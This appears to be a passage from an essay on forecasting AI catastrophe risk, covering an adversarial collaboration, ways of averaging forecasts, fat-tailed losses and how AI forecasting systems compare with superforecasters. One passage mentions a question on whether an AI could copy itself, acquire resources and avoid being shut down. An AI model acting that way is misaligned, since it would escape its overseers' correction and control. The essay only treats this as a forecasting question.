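(An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.)

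The small change that did occur had little to do with argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups understood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well. They also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

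One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organization would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Neither group gave much weight to AI's economic effects in the next few years or to progress in many of its abilities.

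Part of the reason the gap narrowed so little is mathematical. Suppose a concerned person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that METR will make the finding. If it does, they would move to 29% and 3%, a gap of 26 points. If it doesn't, they would move to 24% and 0.5%, a gap of 23.5 points. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is 24 points, the same as before. As long as the concerned person stays above the sceptic, a question can reduce their expected disagreement only if they also disagree about the answer, so the best questions are those on which each side expects the other to be surprised.

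The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, but they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader thought this difference was inherent in the debate, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it would come. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so needing one is a reason for doubt. I think the second reader is right that such arguments usually fail, but their low success rate can't on its own justify a risk estimate as low as 0.1%, because if even one in fifty were right, the risk could be well above that.

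Karger and colleagues suggest that people in the 2022 tournament also failed to persuade each other because they looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk that the outcome would soon embarrass them. Scientists in other fields don't always change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

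### When three methods disagree

A decision-maker often has to act before anyone can resolve such disagreements. Suppose that a survey of researchers gives a certain AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a panel of superforecasters gives it 30%, and a trend model gives it 60%. The arithmetic mean is 33%. The other common choice is to average the odds:

(1/9 × 3/7 × 3/2)^(1/3) = 0.41, and 0.41 / (1 + 0.41) = 29%

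The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of the three methods is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who thinks all three are imperfect readings of the same evidence, and it gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. Extremising either average makes sense only if the methods draw on different information. The choice of average makes little difference here, but it makes a large one for the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, since the arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

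Before choosing an average, a decision-maker can check whether the choice would change the decision. Suppose that the milestone would cause $400 million of damage and a precaution would prevent all of it. The precaution is worth buying if it costs less than $400 million times the probability of the milestone. The table shows the expected gain or loss from buying it, in millions of dollars.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth buying above | If 10% is right | If 30% is right | If 60% is right |
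|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 5% | +20 | +100 | +220 |
| $125 million | 31% | −85 | −5 | +115 |
| $200 million | 50% | −160 | −80 | +40 |

All three methods support buying the cheapest precaution, so more forecasting for that decision would be a waste of money. For a precaution costing $125 million, the two averages lead to opposite decisions, but the choice matters little, because buying has an expected gain of $8 million at 33% and an expected loss of $8 million at 29%. Finding out which method to trust would be worth much more. If each is equally likely to be right, someone who knew which one was right would buy only if it was the method that gives 60%. Their average gain would be $38 million, or $30 million more than from buying without knowing. The money would be better spent on finding out why the trend model and the survey differ than on refining the average.

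One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration similarly argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of a disaster killing 60% of humanity justify the same policy, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". That seems right for safety research, testing and emergency plans, which cost little compared with the possible loss. It is less obviously right for a long worldwide halt to AI development, which might delay cures for diseases and could well be justified at 25% but not at 1%.

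Some analysts prefer not to give a single number. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from this kind of ignorance rather than from chance, so a range describes it better. If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, as with the $20 million precaution, the range is enough to decide. Otherwise the decision-maker still has to choose, and any choice implies a judgment about where in the range the true value is likely to be.

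### Rare events and the size of the loss

The dollar example also assumed that everyone knew how large the damage would be. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, argues that this assumption is usually wrong for extreme events. A yes-or-no question covers only whether an event happens, but losses also depend on how bad it is, so someone who is right about 99 years out of 100 can still go bankrupt in the other one.

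Many kinds of loss, including deaths in wars and pandemics, have what statisticians call fat tails, meaning that the largest events account for much of the total. In a simple model, the chance that a loss exceeds x, once it has passed some threshold K, is (K/x)^α. A smaller α means a fatter tail. For any α above 1, the average loss among events beyond the threshold is

K × α / (α − 1)

Suppose two kinds of AI accident each have a 1% chance per year of costing more than $1 billion. For the first kind, the tail exponent α is 3, so accidents above the threshold cost $1.5 billion on average and add $15 million to the expected yearly loss. For the second, α is 1.1, so they cost $11 billion on average and add $110 million. If α were 1 or less, the average would be infinite. A forecaster who says 1% in both cases gets the same Brier score, although the expected loss from the second kind is over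 seven times as large. Estimating α is hard because it depends on the largest events, which are the rarest.

In a 2022 paper on forecasts of fat-tailed quantities, Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo argued that societies should protect themselves against ruin without waiting for a reliable forecast. Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied that forecasting tournaments were designed to improve the judgments of intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolved quickly, and not to measure fat tails. They saw the two approaches as complementary, because tournaments reward catching real dangers with few false alarms, while Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe. But they asked how he could decide which alarms to act on without at least an unstated estimate of probability. They also admitted that it was unclear how much their methods improve forecasts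 of very rare events.

Both sides seem to me largely right. Scoblic and Tetlock themselves had called an event's probability "a poor proxy for the significance of that event". Forecasters can partly meet Taleb's objection by giving probabilities for several sizes of loss, such as $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. The objection also has less force for human extinction, where the number of deaths is fixed by definition. The difficulty there is estimating the probability, because there are no past extinctions of our species to base it on.

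### AI systems as forecasters

Question clusters and conditional trees need far more forecasts than a panel of people can easily produce. AI systems may be able to produce them, and two organisations have measured how accurate AI forecasts are.

In 2025, language models were still less accurate than the best human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they appeared to beat the site's human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, the best model in October 2025 had a worse Brier score (0.101) than the superforecasters (0.081), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A reader objected that this comparison favoured the humans because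 it compared the median of many superforecasters with a single model.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on the same questions. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome, and zero means a tie. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

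| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two results are too close to show which team is better. Metaculus notes that in the spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

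In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. Half the benchmark's questions concern data series such as share prices, where AI has an advantage because it can look up a lot of information quickly. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those too.

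Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though teamwork and updating are a large part of what makes them accurate. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the human forecasts with those of systems that answered different questions two years later, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

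Good Judgment also complained that the systems might just be copying market prices. On the market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how copying would score on an index where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

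| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were clearly worse than the market price. None was clearly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Considered alone, each beat the price by more than chance would easily explain. So most AI systems did worse than the price they saw, while the best one probably improved on it, as the superforecasters did. Markets are hard to beat, but people can do it. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on the eve of 16 elections, compared with 0.101 for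 the market. Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters scored better whichever party won there.

Alexander (2026) goes further than the institute, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. The Metaculus results support the claim that AI forecasters equal the best people, but not yet that they beat them. Either way, AI forecasting has improved very fast since early 2025. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028 and the median expert expected it to do so by 2030.

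### Cheap forecasts of the distant future

These results all come from questions that resolved within about two years, and mostly within months. Decisions about advanced AI often depend on forecasts over much longer periods. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Alexander paid $8 to ask one system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and 212 sources, it estimated a 7% chance. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The agreement suggests that the systems are consistent, but two systems that read much the same sources could easily share the same mistake.

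Researchers also can't simply test a system on old long-range questions, because it learned from text that describes what happened. They would need a model trained only on text from before the forecast date. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote, recommends a different substitute for feedback, called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgments. This gives them a reason to think hard about a question that won't resolve in their lifetime. But it rewards agreement with other good forecasters, who may all be wrong.

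Cheap forecasts are more clearly useful for the short-range questions that lead towards a distant one. A planner could have a system update its forecasts on 500 related questions every week and check that they are consistent. For example, the probability it gives for a catastrophe should equal the average of its probabilities with and without some warning sign, weighted by how likely the sign is to appear or not. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, points out that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that, and a single probability doesn't show either.

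Conditional forecasts come closer to what they need, but Alexander lists them among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. They are also easy to misread. Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the risk of disaster in any situation, but governments are much more likely to order a pause after an alarming incident.

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without one |
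|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incident | 20% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No incident | 80% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would put the risk of disaster at 8.2% if there is a pause and 2.9% if there isn't. A minister who compared those numbers would conclude that pausing nearly triples the risk, when it actually halves it. To get useful advice, the minister has to ask about the same situation with and without a pause, but forecasters can be scored only on whichever case happens.
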